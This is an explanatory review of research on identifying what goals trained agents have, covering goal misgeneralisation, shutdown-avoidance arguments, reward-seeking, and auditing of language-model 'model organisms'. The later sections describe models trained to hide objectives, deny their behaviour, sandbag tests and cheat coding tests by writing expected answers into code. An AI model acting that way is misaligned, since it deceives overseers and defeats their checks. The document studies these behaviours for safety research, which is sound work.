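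The method has drawbacks. A robot that avoids anything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Calculating the likelihood exactly requires working out how a robot would behave under every reward function Alice could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. They also assumed that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern, but the experts who rated situations one at a time made a systematic error, which this model might treat as a preference. For example, if Alice's reward function keeps a robot at the water all day, the method will tend to infer that she wants it there.

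Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, while inverse reward design infers the designer's intention from a reward function. In a goal identification test, an observer who sees only behaviour and picks a label such as "survive" has to make both inferences. The observer could work out that the reward is exactly half a point per step and still be unsure whether the designer wanted cautious play or stalling.

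### Goals that no reward function can express

Some goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward function, which scores a step using only the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of paths. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

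A maze with two forks is enough to see why. The paths rejoin after the first fork, and the state records only the agent's position. The goal is to turn the same way at both forks. Let l₁ and r₁ be what the agent earns for turning left or right at the first fork, and l₂ and r₂ what it earns at the second, after discounting. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, they earn the same maximum, m:

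l₁ + l₂ = m and r₁ + r₂ = m

Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

(l₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + l₂) = 2m

Neither left-right nor right-left can earn more than m, so both must earn exactly m. An agent that turns a different way each time therefore earns as much as one that keeps to the same side. A reward function can express "always turn left" or "always turn right", but not "pick a side and keep to it".

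The problem disappears if the state also records the agent's first turn, because the designer can then give a point at the second fork for matching it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines a goal more generally, as a preference between whole histories, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines some other goals that Markov rewards cannot always express, which involve several objectives, attitudes to risk or what the agent could have done.

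Tasks that no reward function can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a small environment or reports that none exists.

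An experimenter who starts from descriptions of goals may find that some have no matching reward function. Writing the reward functions first ensures that every candidate goal is expressible, but the test then can't include goals like keeping to one side unless the state has the necessary memory. Using several environments adds another difficulty, because Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward function expresses it in both.

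### Checking that the descriptions fit

In a small environment, the experimenter can calculate the best policy for each reward function before describing the function. The calculation also helps show whether unwanted behaviour comes from the reward function or from poor learning. In a grid exercise from *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), agents headed for a pit both when it was worth 5 points and when it was worth 20. Heading for the pit was the best policy only when it was worth more than about 7.8 points, so the agents with the 5-point pit had learned badly. Describing their goal as "fall into the pit" would fit their behaviour but not their reward function.

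When the best policy is too hard to calculate, someone who doesn't know the reward functions could watch complete games by several agents trained on each one and write down what the agents seem to be doing. These descriptions would include details like waiting beside the last dot. But the observer could also mistake a training failure shared by the agents for a goal, so the experimenter should compare the descriptions with the reward functions before using them.

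Independent judges can then try to match the descriptions to the reward functions. For the four Pacman goals this would probably be too easy, since anyone would match half a point per step alive to "survive" without thinking about the last dot. Judges should therefore also match the descriptions to recordings of good play. A program could do some of this matching. *RDA* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to score how well five videos of each trained policy match a written instruction. For a goal identification test, the judge should score each video against every description, and the intended one should score highest.

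A more precise check is to have people rank recordings by how well they fulfil a description, then compare their ranking with the one the reward function gives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ the number tied only in people's ranking. The score is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Suppose one Pacman clears a level and dies after 400 steps, another circles in a corner for 700 steps, and a third dies after 50. If people think the first fits "survive" best and the third worst, their ranking differs from the reward function's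 on one pair out of three, and the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

The score also seems to help people write better reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained with their weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained with the other five's weights. The groups were tiny and the results varied a lot, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

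The experimenter could also show observers the rule itself, such as "gains half a point for every timestep alive", alongside the label or instead of it. This removes the ambiguity in the word "survive", but observers then have to work out what good play under the rule looks like, and even experts often get this wrong.

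## Does an agent end up with the goal its reward function describes?

Even if a reward function expresses its designer's goal exactly, an agent trained on it may pursue a different goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents whose only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agents' reach. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened with several random seeds.

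Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' skills carry over to new levels but the intended goal doesn't. The CoinRun reward function wasn't at fault, since the agents scored badly on it once the coin had moved. The cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug did have a faulty reward function, which gave it a high score for doing so.

### Several goals fit the same training

Suppose an experimenter tests goal identification on two CoinRun agents, one rewarded for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, both agents see the same screens and receive the same rewards at the same moments. With the same random seed, the two finished networks would be identical. The answer key would still list a different goal for each, and an observer could only guess which was which.

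Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the set of goals that training leaves open the "training-compatible goal set". A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state visited during training, the trained agent takes the best action under that function. In CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. It also includes functions that match these in the states visited during training, whatever rewards they give in other states.

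Amin and Singh called this ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, but here it affects what the agent learns as well as what the observer infers. Adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

Krakovna and Kramar show that we can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing which of the goals compatible with its training it has. They consider an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards in states the agent didn't visit during training don't affect its training behaviour, so swapping them turns one compatible goal into another. The agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. For every compatible goal that would lead the agent to shut down, swapping rewards therefore produces several that would lead it to carry on. If there are nine states the agent can keep returning to, at least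 nine in ten of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

The proof requires that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, and that it can't return to any state it saw in training. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a compatible goal at random. CoinRun is evidence against this assumption, because agents with different seeds all learned to head for the end of the level.

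### What pushes an agent towards one goal

Small changes to the training levels can strongly affect which goal an agent learns. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents missed it far less often in the test, and more variation reduced misses further. An agent that can't see the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers used one as a baseline. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the moved coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

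An agent may learn the wrong goal even if its training includes rare cases where that goal and the intended one conflict. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is somewhere else in a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly when the cheese is there and loses at most 1 when it isn't, so its average return is at most α below the best possible, or 0.01 if the cheese is moved in 1% of mazes. If training only gets within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce a mouse that ignores the cheese.

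Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the mazes where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its return and the best possible return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so the method keeps training on those mazes, even if they were rare at first. They proved that an agent whose worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will also be within ε of the best return in any new mix of the same mazes. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods reduced goal misgeneralisation but didn't always prevent it. The designer must also be able to generate mazes that expose the wrong goal, and the reward function must be correct in them.

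An agent can also come to value something that was only a means to its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a maze where agents earned points only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of them. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in their inventory.

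Examining an agent's network might not settle what its goal is, because different parts of the network can suggest different goals. The CoinRun agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future return. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin made no clear difference to them. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The estimate was highest just before the wall, as if the goal were to reach the wall, but the agent kept running right and went through it all 114 times it got there. A deep Q-network, like the ones Towers and colleagues used for Pacman, can't have this mismatch because it chooses actions directly from its estimates.

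An agent that misses the coin might also have no goal. The same paper therefore compares how well two kinds of explanation predict an agent's path. One assumes that the agent is heading for some square of a grid, and the other that it follows a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. The researchers tested this on paths they had constructed. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for an agent that wandered at random until it came across a memorised route.

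### Choosing between coloured shapes

The CoinRun agents faced only one kind of change. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether agents' preferences stay consistent across hundreds of new situations, and how those preferences depend on training. Their agents moved around eight-by-eight mazes, earning 1 point for reaching a particular object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which gave 12 possible goals.

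Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight black or red objects. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108. None of these agents had seen two objects in the same maze. For part of the study, Brown and Young trained another 190 agents in mazes with a second object that had no effect on the reward.

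After training, every agent faced all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. The set included a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score for each agent. The probability of choosing object A over object B was then

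P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational rule applied to a choice between two objects. Under this rule, an agent that chooses crosses over rings by 3 to 1 and rings over diamonds by 2 to 1 should choose crosses over diamonds by 6 to 1. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, their predictions of which object the agent would choose more often were correct 89.7% of the time. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly coherent, although nothing in training had required this.

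The agents' preferences often didn't match the training reward. An object's shape generally affected their preferences more than its colour did. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that preferred red objects to diamonds. Of all the features, the cross had the strongest influence and black, also the wall colour, had the weakest.

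Agents in other experiments have favoured colour. In a maze experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. The two studies used different networks and different objects, so neither preference will necessarily hold for agents in a new experiment.

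Agents also kept some preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also valued crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

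### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also developed a method called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The method replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the network with ten numbers, which determine the value of each of the four colours and six shapes. The value v of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If it is the only object in the maze, the model agent reaches it with probability

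P = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v))

The method simulates training by repeatedly changing the ten numbers in the direction that most increases

J = P + τ h(P)

Here h(P) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when P is one half. The number τ sets the weight on entropy, and so how far the model agent falls short of perfect reliability. For an object on its own, the changes stop when v reaches 1/τ. If there is a second stage of training, the simulation starts it from the numbers the first stage produced.

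Brown and Young fitted τ, the starting value and a table of feature strengths to the choices of all 298 agents. The table also includes how much training on one feature affects the others. The calculation can be done by hand if those effects are ignored and all values start at zero. The fitted τ was 0.698, so training stops when the object's value reaches 1.43. The strengths were about 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. An object's colour and shape share any increase in its value in proportion to their strengths.

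| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.64 | 1.43 |

In the last row, red was already worth 0.81 when the second stage began. The value of the red cross had to rise by only 0.63, so crosses gained much less than they would have without the first stage. The second stage also raised the value of red, and with it the value of red diamonds. The model agent therefore slightly prefers a red diamond to the red cross it was last trained on, and it still does when the calculation includes the side effects and the fitted starting value.

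In 87.7% of cases, the full method correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often, compared with 77.3% for a version given only the last stage of training. When Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, these figures fell to 79.0% and 71.7%. The method worked almost as well on agents that Brown and Young hadn't used to fit it. The order of the stages mattered less than expected, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous was right 87.1% of the time.

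Two agents most recently trained on the same reward function can therefore have different goals. This wouldn't affect the four Pacman agents if each started from an untrained network. But an experimenter might save time by training one good Pacman player and retraining copies of it on the four reward functions. All four might then keep some of the original goal, so the answer key should record each agent's full training history.

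Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so the quirks of any single agent could be due to its random seed. The general patterns are more reliable because they average over many agents. Brown and Young used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and note that the results might differ for deep Q-networks.

### Does an agent ever pursue reward itself?

The CoinRun agents pursued something that had accompanied reward in training. Some researchers worried that an agent would instead pursue the reward signal itself, for example by taking over the device that produces it. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect agents to care mainly about reward, at least when they learn by policy gradient methods, which directly strengthen the actions that led to reward. Both the CoinRun agents and Brown and Young's agents were trained with these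 methods. Krakovna and Kramar cite Turner for the point that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward.

Turner's main point was that reward changes an agent whether or not the agent thinks about reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped cause the action. If the room has blue walls, Turner saw no more reason to expect the robot to learn to put rubbish away for the sake of reward than for the sake of seeing blue walls.

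One objection is that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching something red in the mazes with red doors. Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return if the agent tries every action in every state many times, but Turner argued that real agents don't explore that thoroughly. A robot that already wanted to put rubbish away, and understood how its training worked, might also avoid pressing its own reward button, because doing so would change what it wanted.

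Critics gave several reasons why some agents might pursue reward after all. Rewards rarely match the task perfectly, so an agent can sometimes get more reward in training by neglecting the task. An agent that understood this and aimed for reward would outscore one that aimed for the task, and training would favour it. Other systems plan explicitly, such as the game-playing program AlphaGo, which searches for the moves most likely to win and is rewarded for winning.

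An agent can also learn to follow changes in reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the rewards sometimes swap during training. A network with no memory learns to pull whichever lever has been giving the reward. If the rewards swap after training ends, it keeps pulling the wrong lever. A network with a memory of its recent rewards can learn to switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, even though its parameters no longer change. Policy gradient training can produce either network, so we can't tell from the training algorithm alone whether an agent will follow the reward.

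Turner later conceded part of the argument, because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking agents more likely than in 2022, but still expects that ordinary training won't produce them unless someone asks for it. Turner also distinguished seeking reward from finding an unintended way to do a task, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. An agent that does this may have the goal of passing the tests without having any goal that involves the reward signal.

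Turner suggested testing an agent by letting it choose between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward. An experimenter could run a similar test by swapping the levers after training and seeing whether the agent changes its choice. This test would be pointless for agents like those in CoinRun, which see only the screen and have no memory, because they can't detect that the reward has changed. It is more useful to ask which visible thing they pursue.

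Both sides of this dispute accept that an agent's goal can differ from its training reward. A critic who thinks an agent pursues reward itself would expect it to abandon the coin if the reward moved elsewhere and the agent could tell. An answer key that lists "reach the coin" as the goal would then be as wrong as it was for the agents that ran to the end of the level.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

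Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its behaviour also depends on how it thinks the environment works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can infer from the agent's past behaviour. They assume that the agent picks the action with the best expected outcome according to its own model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts the results of every action in the original environment.

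The main example is a medical AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and tries to maximise the share of patients who are healthy afterwards. Outcomes also depend on blood pressure, which is at a certain level in 40% of patients. All of these patients become healthy with treatment 1, and half of them (20% of all patients) do with treatment 0. The system will now treat people who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level.

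The observer doesn't know what the system expects to happen to the 60% whose blood pressure the drug changes. The system may expect treatment 1 to cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. The difference could therefore range from 80 percentage points in favour of treatment 1 to 40 points in favour of treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all past results but lead to opposite treatment choices for the new patients.

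They proved when an observer can rule out an action. When the new environment fixes a variable at a value z and the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out action d* if and only if some other action d satisfies

P_d(healthy, z) > P_d*(healthy, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

The left side is the share of patients who had the value z and became healthy with action d, which is the worst result the agent could expect from d in the new environment. The right side is the best result it could expect from d*, because it also counts everyone who didn't have the value z as healthy. For the medical system, the share who become healthy is at least 0.4 with treatment 1 and at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 with treatment 0, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. If almost all patients had already had that blood pressure, the 0.6 would have been close to zero and the agent's choice much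 easier to predict.

Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range further. But if the observer knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action. These limits allow for every model the agent might have, so a real agent could be more predictable to an observer who knew something about how it learned.

Goal misgeneralisation makes prediction harder still. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that has learned to value something other than the measured outcome. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they can't rule out any behaviour in the new environment. Suppose instead that when a patient is healthy by the official measure, the agent's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The possible advantage of treatment 0 then grows from 40 to 64 percentage points, and that of treatment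 1 from 80 to 82. An observer can therefore still infer something when the agent's goal is closely related to the training reward, though less than if the two matched perfectly.

Testing an agent in a new environment may not settle whether it learned the goal its reward function describes, because a mistaken belief can produce the same behaviour as a different goal. For example, an agent trained with a coin beside the wall at the end of each level may run past a coin placed elsewhere because its goal is to reach the end, or because it seeks the coin but fails to recognise it away from the wall. Placing the coin beside a wall that is not at the end of the level would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that seeks coins but recognises them only beside walls should stop there.

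### Separating features that usually go together

Before running a goal identification test, an experimenter can list the things that usually accompany each reward in training and build levels that separate them from the reward. The table lists some possibilities for the four Pacman agents.

| Training reward | What might accompany it | A level that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Entering corridors Pacman hasn't visited | A new corridor with no dots beside a familiar one that has been refilled |
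| Energy pills and blue ghosts | Going to the usual locations of the pills | Pills in other parts of the maze |
| Staying alive | Moving away from the nearest ghost | A safe corner that Pacman can reach only by first moving towards a ghost |
| Losing a life | Moving towards ghosts | Blue ghosts, which can't kill Pacman |

Choices between pairs, like those in Brown and Young's mazes, would also show how strong each preference is and whether the preferences are coherent. An experimenter could adapt the method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues to find revealing levels that nobody thought of, by searching for levels where the trained agent's regret is highest. High regret can also come from a lack of skill, so the experimenter would need to check whether the agent is still moving competently towards something.

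Some of these levels could go into the training set. If coins, pills or coloured shapes appear in varied places and combinations, fewer goals fit the training, and the training reward becomes a more reliable guide to the agent's goal. The experimenter should keep other levels for testing, since good behaviour on training levels doesn't show what the agent will do elsewhere. A set of levels can't separate every pair of features, but it can cover the goals on the list and their most likely substitutes.

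The list of answers should also include these substitutes, because someone who watches a CoinRun agent run past several coins can't give the best answer if "reach the end of the level" isn't an option. The experimenter could then mark each answer twice, once against the training reward and once against the goal that best predicts the agent's choices in the new levels. In this example, "reach the end of the level" would be correct only on the second mark.

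## Can the same design be used on language models?

Researchers can run a version of the goal identification test on language models. They make several copies of one model, train each copy to behave in a particular way, and ask investigators who don't know about the training to find out what each copy learned. As before, the researchers know the right answers. They call the trained copies model organisms, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

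*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 model organisms made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. There are four models for each of 14 behaviours, which include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and withholding information from users who might harm animals.

### What is different about language models

Someone who watches Pacman for long enough will see most of what can happen in the maze, but nobody can see a language model respond to every possible message. Investigators therefore have to choose what to ask. In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else, so an investigator who never mentions Anthropic will probably miss it.

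There is usually no list of candidates either. In AuditBench, the investigator makes ten guesses, and a language model decides whether any of them matches the real behaviour. Ten random picks from a list of the 14 behaviours would include the right one 71% of the time, but without a list the chance rate is unknown. An investigator might guess flattery without any evidence, for example, because it is a well-known fault of language models. Marking the guesses about each model against the behaviours of the other models would give an estimate of the chance rate.

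Unlike a Pacman agent, a language model can also describe what it does, truthfully or not. It can flatter a user in one conversation and deny doing so in the next. Many of the AuditBench models at first readily admitted to their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further not to.

Some of the behaviours are habits rather than goals. One kind of model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which serves no obvious purpose. Another steers conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached to it. Creating that attachment is closer to a goal, because the model can pursue it in different ways with different users.

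### Games with human investigators

Researchers call the test an auditing game when teams of people investigate the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights (the numbers in its network) and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, did not.

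Access probably made a difference, but one team's failure is weak evidence of that. Access to the training data also changes what is being tested, because a team that searches the data may find out what the researchers taught the model without learning much from its behaviour. This is like an observer finding the reward function written down.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used ten models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Exchanging messages wasn't enough to identify these models. Several other methods looked promising after the game, but the researchers knew by then which models were underperforming, and they caution that the methods might not have worked during the game. They couldn't estimate a detection rate because they had only one investigating team, which couldn't play again once it knew the answers.

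### Automated investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program as the investigator. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and keeps no memory between runs, so they could repeat each investigation 16 times. The investigator could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The table shows how often it found the right behaviour with some of these tools.

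| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with help | The model continues a piece of text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with help | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | The investigator writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | Another auditing program supplies records of its own test conversations | 30.9% |
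| Honesty steering | Changes the model's internal activity in a direction linked to honest answers | 22.3% |

"With help" means that another language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without this help, the first three tools did no better than chat alone. One reason is that the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it.

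User sampling, in which the model writes users' messages, exposed the bias towards Anthropic in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had included such users, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. The investigator rarely found the bias by chat alone.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. To stop the models from admitting to the behaviour, the researchers trained some on examples of unrevealing answers, and others on those plus examples of confessions to avoid.

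The investigator's success rate, averaged over the tools, was 51.3% with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and from unrevealing answers only. It was 22.2% with the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and from both kinds of answer. No tool raised the success rate with the hardest models by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered it.

Text completion with help did best on the models trained on documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% for the two kinds of concealment training. This may be because a model that has learned from thousands of documents about its own behaviour is likely to write something similar when it continues a piece of text. If so, the investigator would be recovering the training material, which is easier than inferring a goal from behaviour.

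Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave mixed results. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity into features that people can label. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its features included one for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. People in the Pacman study similarly failed to use most of the information in the reward forecast.

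Extra evidence could also distract the investigator. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, which gave the investigator false leads. With Petri, the investigator recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it recognised the animal welfare models in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Petri's conversations mostly gave models chances to commit serious sabotage, and the investigator relied on those conversations instead of exploring for itself.

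### Are the trained-in behaviours realistic?

Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model showed the behaviour it was trained to have more than the original Llama did. But a model that picks up a behaviour during ordinary training may be harder to investigate. They point out that such a behaviour may be more spread out in the network, whereas narrow training changes a small, readable part. The original Llama also had quirks, and an investigator who correctly reported one would get no credit.

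*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three criteria for a good model organism. It should show the intended behaviour when it is supposed to and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's knowledge and ability to hold a conversation. Its written reasoning and internal activity should look natural, without obvious traces of the training.

Researchers have checked many existing model organisms only against the first criterion. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. On average, these models kept 86% of the original model's conversation score but only 47% of its natural reasoning score. Some gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, because their training had consisted of one-word answers. If an investigator fails to find the hidden rule in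 such a model, this damage may be the reason.

Wang and colleagues also trained their own models to give biased answers to medical questions. One kind diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third chose low doses for Asian patients. They trained some models by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy a target answer, and others by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO preserved more of the original model's medical knowledge.

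They preserved still more by mixing the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

Setting q = 1 gives the trained model, and q = 0 gives the original. For one model with the age bias, lowering q to 0.8 did not make the biased answer less common, but at 0.6 or below the bias was too weak to meet their standard. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original's.

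An automated investigator then examined 163 of these models. It did best with models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. Damage to a model was not consistently related to how much the tools revealed. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias in both their reasoning and their internal activity. Among models with the gender bias, those better at conversation revealed less in their internal activity. These are correlations, so the damage may not be the cause.

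The criteria rule out some obvious flaws, but they measure realism by closeness to the original model. Wang and colleagues did not compare their models with models that acquired the same bias through ordinary training. Such a model might differ from its original in many ways, because ordinary training also changes much else.

A high rate of biased answers also doesn't show what a model has learned, just as reaching the coin in training didn't show what goal the CoinRun agents had. A model that chooses low doses for Asian patients might have learned a rule about doses, or a broader preference for treating those patients cautiously. When Wang and colleagues translated the internal activity of one such model into words, "minimal" and "minimizing" appeared beside the mention of an Asian patient, which fits both explanations. Questions about surgery or tests, which don't involve doses, would help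 distinguish the two.

### Reconstructing the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning can also be applied to language models, because developers often train them with reinforcement learning. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward by comparing the language model before and after this training.

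If training finds the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty, the two models are related by

π_after(τ|x) = π_before(τ|x) exp(R(x,τ)/λ) / Z(x)

Here x is the user's prompt, τ is a response, R is the reward and λ is the size of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x,τ) = λ log(π_after(τ|x)/π_before(τ|x)) + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response has the highest reward.

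Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt. Training raises the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.6, lowers the second from 0.2 to 0.1 and lowers the third from 0.6 to 0.3. With λ = 1, the reward for the first response is log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8, higher than for the second. The second and third earn the same reward, because training halved the probability of both. Someone who saw only the trained model would probably think the third earned more than the second, since the model gives it three times as often.

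Beigi and colleagues only need to collect responses, not to know these probabilities. They show a new network five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train it to score the trained model's response highest. The best way to do this is to score each response by how much more likely training has made it, so the scores approximate the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt.

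The test of the method started from one model, Llama-2-7B, and used five known reward models. This is close to the design of the Pacman study, with the reward models providing the correct answers. The rank correlation between the reconstructed reward and the true one was between 0.81 and 0.89. The two rewards gave the same response the higher score in 84% to 88% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

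These figures compare each reconstruction with its own reward model. But all five reward models probably favour clear and helpful responses, so a reconstruction of one might also correlate well with the others. Testing goal identification would mean checking whether each reconstruction is closer to its own reward model than to the other four, which would be easy to do with Beigi and colleagues' set-up.

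Beigi and colleagues also retrained the starting model using the reconstructed reward. In one comparison, the true reward model gave the starting model's responses 2.15, the original trained model's 4.55 and the retrained model's 4.41, so retraining reproduced about 94% of the original improvement. But a model trained by DPO to prefer the original trained model's responses scored 4.52 without a reconstructed reward. Reproducing the behaviour is therefore not strong evidence that the reconstructed reward is right, and Beigi and colleagues aim only for a reward that explains what training changed.

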